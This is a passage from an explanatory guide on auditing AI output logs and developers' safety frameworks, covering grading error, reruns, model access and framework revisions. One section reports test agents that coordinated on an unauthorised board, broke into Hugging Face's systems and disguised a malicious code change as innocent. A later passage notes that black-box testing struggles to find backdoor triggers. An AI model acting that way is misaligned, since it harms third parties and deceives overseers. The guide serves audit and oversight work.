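The auditor can split the grading into two stages so that the team's reason for an answer doesn't influence the graders' first verdict. In the first stage, graders see the conversation, the answer and the rules in force, and record a verdict that they can't change later. In the second, they see the rule and reason the team cited, and judge whether these fit the answer. If a grader rejects an answer but then finds the team's reason convincing, the auditor has both verdicts and can ask another grader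 to decide.

Graders who see one good answer after another may stop paying attention. To keep them alert, the auditor can mix in bad answers that doctors have written for this purpose, without telling the graders which ones they are. The share that the graders catch also shows how well they grade.

### How grading errors change the result

The sample sizes above hold only if graders make no errors. Bradley University's *Intro to Sampling and Attribute Sampling* (1999), a set of lecture notes for accountants, separates sampling risk, the risk that the sample is not representative, from nonsampling risk, which includes the risk that an auditor fails to recognise an error. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

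Suppose graders catch a share *s* of bad answers and wrongly reject a share *f* of good ones. If the true error rate is *e*, the rate that they report will on average be:

reported rate = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the true error rate is 0.5%, graders who catch 80% of bad answers and wrongly reject 1% of good ones will report a rate of about 1.4%, so a log that meets its 99% target will appear to miss it. A failing log can also appear to pass. If the true rate is 1.5% and the graders catch 60% of bad answers and never reject a good one, they will report 0.9%.

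An auditor who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards:

*e* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

When errors are rare, this correction is sensitive to how often graders wrongly reject good answers. With a reported rate of 1.4% and *s* at 80%, the estimate of *e* is 0.5% if graders reject 1% of good answers, but 1.1% if they reject 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that they reject fewer than 0.1%, the auditor would have to test them on about 3,000 answers known to be good. Having a second panel re-examine every rejection usually takes less work. However, a panel that sees only rejections can only improve the team's score, so the auditor should also give it a random sample of the answers the first graders accepted.

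An auditor needs a larger sample if graders miss some errors. If graders catch 80% of bad answers, a 1% error rate looks like 0.8%, and the auditor needs 373 clean entries instead of 299. If they catch half, the auditor needs 598. These figures hold only if graders miss bad answers at random. If they always miss the same kind, such as those involving heart attacks that look like indigestion, a larger sample won't reveal those errors.

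AI graders make it practical to read the whole log, which removes sampling error but leaves grading errors. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, completed its first guidance on best practice in 2026. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, check the grader for bias and calibration, and apply the same scoring criteria throughout. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever is easy to score automatically. For example, an evaluator of the advice assistant might check whether the answer contains "999" instead of whether a frightened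 reader would understand it.

The network wrote mainly about tests of what models can do, and its validation advice needs an addition when failures are rare. A representative sample then contains too few bad answers to show whether an AI grader can recognise them, so the grader, like human reviewers, should also grade a batch with many bad answers. The auditor should report how many of these the grader catches.

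### Seventy thousand messages in six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Two staff members from the AI safety nonprofit METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another such nonprofit, examined the records under terms agreed with OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

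The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, which the agents had split into about 1.2 million entries. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word). Three people could not read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and paid for it with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

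For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by a keyword search for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the 100 concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

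OpenAI then supplied a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the investigators repeated the test, their AI analysts found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues therefore conclude that the agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. One untraced message in 100 supports "at least 95%" with 95% confidence, so "well over" is slightly too strong if it rests on the sample alone. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimate that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity.

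This is a good model for auditors of other logs. Because the messages and transcripts came from separate records, the investigators could measure what was missing instead of asking OpenAI whether the set was complete. But the result also depended on how thoroughly someone searched. When OpenAI looked harder for the people who wrote the original fifteen messages, it found six in the 285 transcripts, twice as many as the investigators had.

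The investigators list other mistakes by their AI analysts. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for tampered records found 96 cases but missed others. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had little time to use the results of three of the twelve sweeps. Greenblatt later wrote that the analysts' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted by Mother Jones.

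The failure most relevant to graders was that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first may have made it sound worse than it was, partly because other agents had approved the change. Neither analyst was grading a log of advice, but both had read the agent's justification before judging its action, which auditors try to prevent by hiding the logged reasons.

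About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. Where possible, an auditor should use a grader from a different developer, preferably two, though models from different companies may still share blind spots.

The investigators' work on timing shows how a validation test can make a method look more accurate than it is. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered times that had close neighbours and were easy to predict. The worst prediction was about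 nine hours off. The investigators acknowledged these limits and also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions as a separate check.

Despite these problems, the investigation was probably much better than the alternatives. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation would not have been feasible in the time available without AI, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. An auditor who can't read everything can reasonably have AI search the whole log for suspicious entries and have people grade a random sample to estimate the percentage of entries with faults. The AI's mistakes then affect which faults the auditor finds, but not the estimated percentage.

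### Asking the same question again

Reperformance means that the auditor repeats a procedure to see whether it gives the recorded result. A language model's answers can vary between runs even when the operator sets the randomness to zero, because small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can change a word, and then everything after it. An auditor therefore can't treat a different answer as proof that the log is false.

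Instead, the auditor compares the recorded answers with the range of answers that the model gives now. To do this fairly, the auditor has to recreate the logged conditions, and replay the recorded results of any tools instead of calling them again. (Nobody wants the audit to send a second set of emails.)

Suppose all 50 logged answers to emergency questions are correct, but when the auditor puts the same questions to the same model many times, only 90% of the new answers are correct. At 90% accuracy, the model's chance of getting all 50 right the first time would have been 0.9^50, or about 1 in 200. The auditor should then ask whether the team edited the answers, chose the best of several attempts, or used a different model. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a change to the product's search index, and the team should be able to document it.

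Re-running also helps the auditor estimate how the assistant will handle future emergencies, which reading the log can't settle. An auditor who reads all 50 logged emergency answers and finds no fault can say, with no sampling error, that all 50 were justified. But 50 answers are a small sample for predicting how the assistant will handle the next emergency. An assistant that fails 2% of the time would get all 50 right more than a third of the time, and the data are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. A team that advertises the assistant's safety is making a claim about future emergencies, even if every logged answer was justified.

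To test an assistant, the auditor needs new questions as well as repeats. Asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a much better idea of how the assistant treats users in general than asking one question 1,000 times, which measures very precisely how it answers that question. The auditor can then repeat the questions that got worrying answers. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the new questions should look like those real users ask.

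Sometimes auditors can't re-run a model because it is no longer available. About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and its own researchers couldn't use it either. There were sensible reasons to deactivate a model that had just helped attack another company, but the investigators could then only study what the agents had written and done, and could not re-run them under different circumstances to see what would have changed.

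Once a model has been retired, an auditor can still grade its recorded answers, but can't test the logged reasons by changing the facts in the questions or estimate how often the model would have failed. Running the questions on its successor mostly measures the successor. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends "stable access", which lets outsiders keep using the same model after newer versions replace it. A team that builds on another company's model should try to get this into its contract before the model is retired. If it can't, it should tell readers that its results may become impossible to repeat.

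### What each depth of access allows

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They wrote for evaluators who test whether models have dangerous abilities, but their three levels also fit an audit of the example log:

| Level | What the outsider gets | What it would add to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: "black-box" access and minimal information | Can send questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Re-running questions, and changing one fact at a time |
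| AL2: "grey-box" access and substantial information | Can also see the probabilities of possible next words and some internal activity, change the sampling settings, and train the model further on chosen data | Estimating how often an answer would occur with far fewer runs, and looking for behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out |
| AL3: "white-box" access and comprehensive information | Can also see and alter the model's full internal activity, and control how further training changes it | Looking inside the model for influences that the logged reasons omit |

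The division of model access into black, grey and white boxes comes from work that Casper and colleagues published in 2024. They found that black-box methods were unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. If a certain phrase makes the assistant in the example log recommend one company's medicine, and one user in a million types that phrase, neither 299 logged answers nor 10,000 new questions are likely to reveal the backdoor. An auditor with access to the model's internals has more ways to search for it but may still miss it.

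An auditor who only wants to know whether the logged answers complied with the rules needs a complete log and good graders, and would learn little more from the model's internals. Deeper access, at AL2 or AL3, is worth having only when the auditor is checking claims about why the assistant gave an answer or what it would never do.

Auditors can learn different things from training records than from a model's outputs or internals. At the minimal level, the developer lists the topics it excluded from the training data and the areas its safety training covered. At the substantial level, it also gives proportions, such as how much of the data could serve harmful purposes and how much of that got past the filters. At the comprehensive level, evaluators can search the data under supervision. An auditor of the advice assistant could then check whether the team had trained the model on the auditor's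 test questions, in which case good answers would mean very little.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to infer its size and parts of its design, and leaked details of weaknesses in its safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators examine the model's internals through an interface while its weights stay on the company's servers. They concede that some of the privacy technology is still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

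Time can matter as much as depth. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model until its release. The auditor then has to check which version the public received and repeat at least some of the tests on it.

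## What published documents can show without an independent review

Most readers of the example log have only what the team published: 12 rules, 10,000 answers with reasons, and a score. They will never see the team's servers, staff or internal records. The published material may be enough to disprove the team's claim but is rarely enough to confirm it.

### What publication achieves

A publisher that publishes a dated rule can't easily claim later that it promised something else. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. There was a missed deadline to report only because the policy had set one in writing. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal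 risk, but outsiders had to take that judgment on trust.

Outsiders with no access to a company can also compare its promises with its actions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues give an example from the AI company xAI in the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, from August 2025, had no such thresholds.

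Readers of a framework also learn what to ask for. In the self-published essay *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Samadi (2026) points out that OpenAI's framework names the reports and approvals that should precede a release. When OpenAI says it released a model with adequate safeguards, a reader can ask which report assessed the safeguards and who accepted the remaining risk.

Finally, outsiders can repeat some of the work. A doctor could regrade the 50 emergency answers in the example log, and a student could check whether the team's verdicts add up to its score.

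### When one team does everything

Writing the rules, choosing which answers to log, grading them and reporting the score all require judgement. When one team does all four, a series of small, defensible choices can raise the score a lot.

Suppose the assistant really gave 10,600 answers, and a panel of independent doctors would reject 600 of them. Here is how the team could still arrive at 99%:

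| Stage | Answers counted | Unjustified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent doctors judge every answer | 10,600 | 600 | 94.3% |
| The team applies its own rules | 10,600 | 350 | 96.7% |
| The team leaves out unfinished conversations | 10,000 | 200 | 98.0% |
| The team's own staff do the grading | 10,000 | 100 | 99.0% |

- **Rules:** none of the 12 rules requires a warning about side effects. The only fault in 250 of the 600 answers is that they lack one, so the team counts them as justified.
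- **Cases:** the team excludes 600 conversations because the users left before the end. Some may have left because the advice was bad, and 150 of the other 350 faulty answers are in this group.
- **Grading:** the graders work alongside the people who built the assistant. They give it the benefit of the doubt on half of the 200 faulty answers that remain.
- **Reporting:** the team publishes the total. It doesn't mention that 12 of the 100 answers it rejected were among the 50 emergencies, a failure rate of 24%.

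Nobody on the team has lied, and they may all sincerely believe the 99%.

Readers of the published documents could notice that the rules don't mention side effects, and they could find the lenient verdicts and the emergency failures by regrading the log. But they couldn't discover the 600 missing conversations unless the team disclosed them. A team that wants outsiders to trust its score should therefore publish the answers it kept and say how many it excluded and why.

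### Praise from chatbots and citation counts

A publisher without an independent review may offer other endorsements. For example, it might paste its rules and results into a chatbot and publish a reply that describes the framework as rigorous and the results as credible.

The chatbot has read only what the team gave it, so its reply can't account for the missing conversations. The team worded the question too, and a model's answer can depend on what the user seems to believe. The team can also ask again if it doesn't like the first reply. Even if only one reply in ten is enthusiastic, a team that asks 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one to quote.

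A reader can test a chatbot's praise of a decision framework by giving the same chatbot a damaged version of the documents, for example one with a rule that people with chest pain should lie down and wait. If the chatbot still calls the framework rigorous, its praise of the original is not evidence of rigour. Chatbots can be useful for finding faults, such as two rules that contradict each other, because anyone can confirm a specific fault by reading the rules, whereas they can't confirm a general verdict this way.

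A citation count measures how often other documents mention a work, so it includes papers that cite the 12 rules as an example of a bad framework and papers in which the team cites itself. Even 500 admiring citations could all come from people who never opened the log. An auditor should look for the few authors who regraded the answers or asked the assistant the questions again, because one such attempt is better evidence than all the other citations together.

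### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

Careful outsiders can still learn a lot from documents alone. In a study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risks, and governance.

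The researchers scored each company on each criterion, from 0% if its framework didn't mention the matter to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we will" earned more than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. They published their reasoning and the relevant quotations for all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can identify the point in dispute.

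Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers set a deliberately high standard, because companies have had decades to develop risk management in aviation and only a few years in advanced AI. But they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with every best practice |
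|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The large gap in governance suggests that most companies could do much better just by copying their competitors. Even the best practices on acceptable risk score poorly, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods yet.

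The wording of the frameworks matters a great deal to an auditor. In its framework, xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system that poses a serious risk, so it could leave such a system running without breaking its commitment. Most companies used similar language about pausing development. They also avoided numbers, and none scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

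Few of the 12 companies had promised to let anyone check their work. Seven scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit, though it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only whether staff followed procedure. Promises of external audit were more common. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual outside reviews, which it limited to procedure. OpenAI scored 50% for outside checks on its security and safeguards, but had not promised an audit of whether it follows its framework. All 12 scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

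The scores measure what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also did not assess the quality of the promised processes. A company could earn credit for thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find problems.

G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers suggest that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. This gives the study a conflict of interest, though readers can check the reasoning behind G42's scores.

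Rankings also depend on what the raters count. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A reviewer would need access to internal records to learn whether either company kept its promises.

### Whether outsiders can repeat published results

AI developers also publish many test scores, which outsiders could in principle check by rerunning the tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how often the public record contains enough information to do so. They combined about 100,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

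To repeat a test, an outsider needs at least the settings for the model's randomness and maximum answer length. At least one necessary setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Tests of AI agents require more information, such as the limits on what the agent could do, and this was missing in every case.

Developers reported even less than outsiders. The researchers had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the necessary settings and the developers reported none. However, the researchers collected much of their data automatically from leaderboards and existing databases, so they may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere.

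Leaving out the settings protects a publisher from criticism. Suppose an outsider asks the assistant the questions in the example log again and finds that only 95% of the new answers are justified. If the team never published its settings, it can reply that the outsider used the wrong ones, and nobody outside the team can tell who is right. The length limit alone could change the result, because a short limit might cut off an answer before the instruction to call an ambulance.

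A published score can also leave unclear which test it came from. Reuel and colleagues traced a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on "MATH", a mathematics benchmark. The figure was for one section of a version called MATH-500. Someone who tested GPT-5 on a different version could get a different score without either result being wrong.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 7.2% of the combinations with several sources, but in 94 of the 181 cases (52%) where different organisations had reported the same measure. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Results that came only from the developer were much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for benchmarks of AI agents (15.1%).

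The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose about their models and business practices, also found large gaps. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. But the researchers had added new questions and new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean developers became more secretive. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous system.

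### When the publisher changes the criterion

Outsiders can hold a company to a published rule only until the company changes it. After missing its three-month testing deadline in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, it made what it called a minor revision, shortening the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to withstand. The list had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders.

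The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Since 2023, the policy had consisted mainly of "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. The company had called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

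In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that language. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that some of the old commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

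Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. The thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

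According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy created a bad incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to. This is plausible when one company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and bears the consequences. Removing the consequences is one solution, but Anthropic could also have let an independent party decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, if it could have found one with enough expertise.

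Critics objected most strongly to the loss of the implied pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. A third said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

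In the post, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. The warning in the first version was narrower than he suggested. Williams and Freund found that its exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, which many readers seem to have missed.

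Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first but became more positive, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also preferred that a company break its commitments openly rather than silently. However, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. They also describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and only narrow conditions trigger outside review of its risk reports.

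Anthropic at least gave its reasons and kept the old versions online. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced a threshold that mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with one about "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. It also removed the names of three councils responsible for oversight. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They accept that the company's internal practice may not have changed, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

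An auditor has to name the exact version of a framework and the dates it was in force. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The team behind the example log could mislead a careless auditor by scoring 97%, relaxing a rule, regrading the same answers and announcing 99%. To prevent this, the auditor can ask for the score under both the old and new rules.

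Frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should publish early, imperfect frameworks and improve them, much as they do with their products. Other industries can study past accidents, but nobody can yet study the AI systems people worry about most, and rigorous methods might take decades to develop. He suggested that critics pay less attention to a lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve open questions.

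Treating a framework as an experiment is a good reason to publish a rough one instead of waiting for a perfect one, but it also limits what the publisher can claim. Complying with an experimental framework doesn't show that a model is safe, because nobody yet knows whether the framework works. Stelling and colleagues similarly distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account, and conclude that current ones are better suited to learning.

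### A ladder of evidence

A reader can judge a publisher's claim by how far it has climbed a ladder with five rungs:

| Rung | What has happened | What a reader of the example log can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | The team has released dated rules, the log and its score. | The team has made a definite claim and can't easily deny it later. |
| 2. Repeatable | The team has also released the settings, versions and grading instructions that a stranger would need. | Outsiders could check much of the work, but perhaps nobody has. |
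| 3. Criticised by outsiders | People with no ties to the team have looked for faults and published what they found. | Some of the faults visible in the documents have probably come to light, but missing answers may not have. |
| 4. Independently reviewed | A party that the team doesn't control has tested the claim against stated criteria, using records the team didn't publish. | The reviewer's conclusion applies to that version and period, with the stated level of assurance. |
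| 5. Audited repeatedly | Independent auditors, preferably not always the same ones, have returned at intervals and after major changes. | The result is less likely to depend on one reviewer's mistakes or one good period. |

Publication, repeatability and independent review don't always go together. Stelling and colleagues criticised frameworks that describe no results for anyone to repeat, and most of the test scores that Reuel and colleagues collected are published but not repeatable. An auditor can also review a confidential log that the team will never publish.

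The team can reach the second rung by itself, but the third depends on outside interest. A famous company's framework attracts critics within hours, while a small team's may attract none, and the lack of criticism then shows only that nobody has looked. The team could invite two or three likely critics to examine the log, then publish whatever they write.

If the team replaces the model or rewrites the rules, the old reviews still apply to the old answers, but a claim about the new version starts again at the lowest level of support.

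## What an auditor examines inside an AI developer

Outsiders can criticise a safety framework from its text alone, but most of the evidence of whether the developer followed it is inside the company, in test logs, approval messages, access records and people's memories. A practical way to examine this evidence is to pick one model release and trace the decision through the framework from start to finish.

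### Following one release

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks. An auditor needs both documents, because OpenAI warns that they may define catastrophic risk differently.

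Imagine that another developer has adopted the same wording and released a model, M, on 1 June. An auditor arrives in September and works through nine steps:

| Step | Document | Interview | Independent test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Threat models for M, including risks the company considered and dropped | Authors of the threat models | Outside specialists list ways M could cause severe harm before they see the company's list | Nobody assessed a serious risk that the framework covers |
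| Thresholds | The dated rule for turning test scores into a risk tier | Whoever set the rule | The auditor applies the rule to the raw scores | Someone changed the rule after seeing M's scores |
| Capability tests | A list of every test run, including abandoned ones | Engineers who ran the tests | The auditor repeats a sample and tries harder to bring out M's abilities | Modest extra effort puts M in a higher tier |
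| Safeguards | The written case for accepting the remaining risk | Staff who monitor misuse | Specialists attack the live product | The product lacks a safeguard that the written case relies on |
| Authority to stop | The signed decision and the advice behind it | The person who signed, and anyone who advised against release | An engineer tries to release a dummy model without approval | The approval came after the release, or the system doesn't require one |
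| Exceptions | The register of waivers | Members of the release team | The auditor compares the times of the tests and the release | M skipped a step and no waiver covers it |
| Internal use | Records of who used M before 1 June and what it could access | Employees who used it early | The auditor compares access logs with the date of the first risk assessment | M had wide access to company systems before anyone assessed it |
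| Incidents | All reports, including those that staff dismissed | Staff on call | The auditor picks users' complaints and traces each into the incident log | A serious report never reached an investigator |
| Changes to the framework | Every version, the changelog and committee minutes | Lawyers who decide which changes are material | The auditor compares the versions line by line | The company weakened a rule without recording it |

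The independent test is the most important part of each step, since the company wrote the documents and employs the people in the interviews.

### Where the wording leaves room

OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under the framework, severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation, and it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. An auditor can check that the monitoring exists but can't find that a model was too manipulative to release, because OpenAI has set no threshold for this.

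The other three categories have tiers. A model can reach the top tier for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Careful people could disagree about "many" and "hardened". OpenAI also sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The developer of M could therefore choose a lower tier than the scores suggest and still comply. The auditor should read the reasons staff wrote down at the time and check whether they were as sceptical of reassuring results as of alarming ones, because a company that looks for flaws in a test only when the score is alarming will tend to conclude that its models are safe.

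A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers didn't try hard to bring that ability out. OpenAI treats a single attempt to do so as a lower bound on what users may achieve, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it was. Suppose the warning level on a hacking test is 60% and M scored 52% in the developer's test. If the auditor's specialists reach 63% after a week with better tools, the developer's result had not ruled out the higher tier.

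Before releasing a model, OpenAI documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. An auditor can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Because releases can be delayed, the auditor should check whether the newer model came out on time.

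The framework doesn't name anyone who can stop a release. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another for complying with the EU's code, and it refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how the company governs deployment. An auditor should ask several people separately who could have stopped M, then ask whoever they name when they last refused a release. If each person names someone else, perhaps nobody had the authority, or whoever had it didn't know.

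The framework has no procedure for exceptions either. An empty register of waivers may mean that M went through every step, or that staff skip steps without recording it. Timestamps in the company's systems can often show which is true. If the safeguard tests finished on 3 June, two days after the release, someone made an exception, even if they didn't record it.

The framework is particularly vague about internal use. OpenAI applies it to released models and "in some cases internally", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. If M spent April writing code inside the company, the auditor can't tell whether the framework applied to it until someone explains which internal cases it covers.

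Anthropic has already faced a dispute of this kind. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that version 3.0 of the company's policy required it to publish an analysis within 30 days of some internal deployments, and that it did not do so for Claude Mythos. The allegation is unverified. An auditor could probably settle the facts quickly by finding out when staff first used the model and for what, but people might still disagree about what the rule means.

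Some of OpenAI's commitments, like some in xAI's framework, are impossible to break because they use the word "may". OpenAI "may" consult outside experts about a model and "may" hold a retrospective after an incident. Its incident procedure is firmer on other points, such as investigating the cause and extent of each incident.

OpenAI promises to publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, and to present the change to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its legal department oversees the process. The auditor should therefore concentrate on changes the company classed as immaterial, especially any it made while M was being tested.

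### Designing a compliance review

Companies may want something cheaper than an examination of all nine steps. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options for a narrower review. The reviewers check only whether a company adheres to its safety framework, and the researchers avoid the stronger word "audit".

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and of protecting secrets, but know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper appeared. For anything beyond a minimal review, Homewood and colleagues suggest combining an accounting firm with technical specialists, though this costs more and can make it unclear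 who is responsible for a mistake.

They sort the evidence into four types:

- Structural evidence describes how the company means to govern itself, for example in organisation charts and board minutes.
- Procedural evidence includes internal reports, process documents and approval emails.
- Operational evidence comes from watching people work and interviewing them about what they do in practice.
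- Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests.

With only structural evidence, a reviewer might learn who was supposed to approve M but not whether the tests behind the approval took place.

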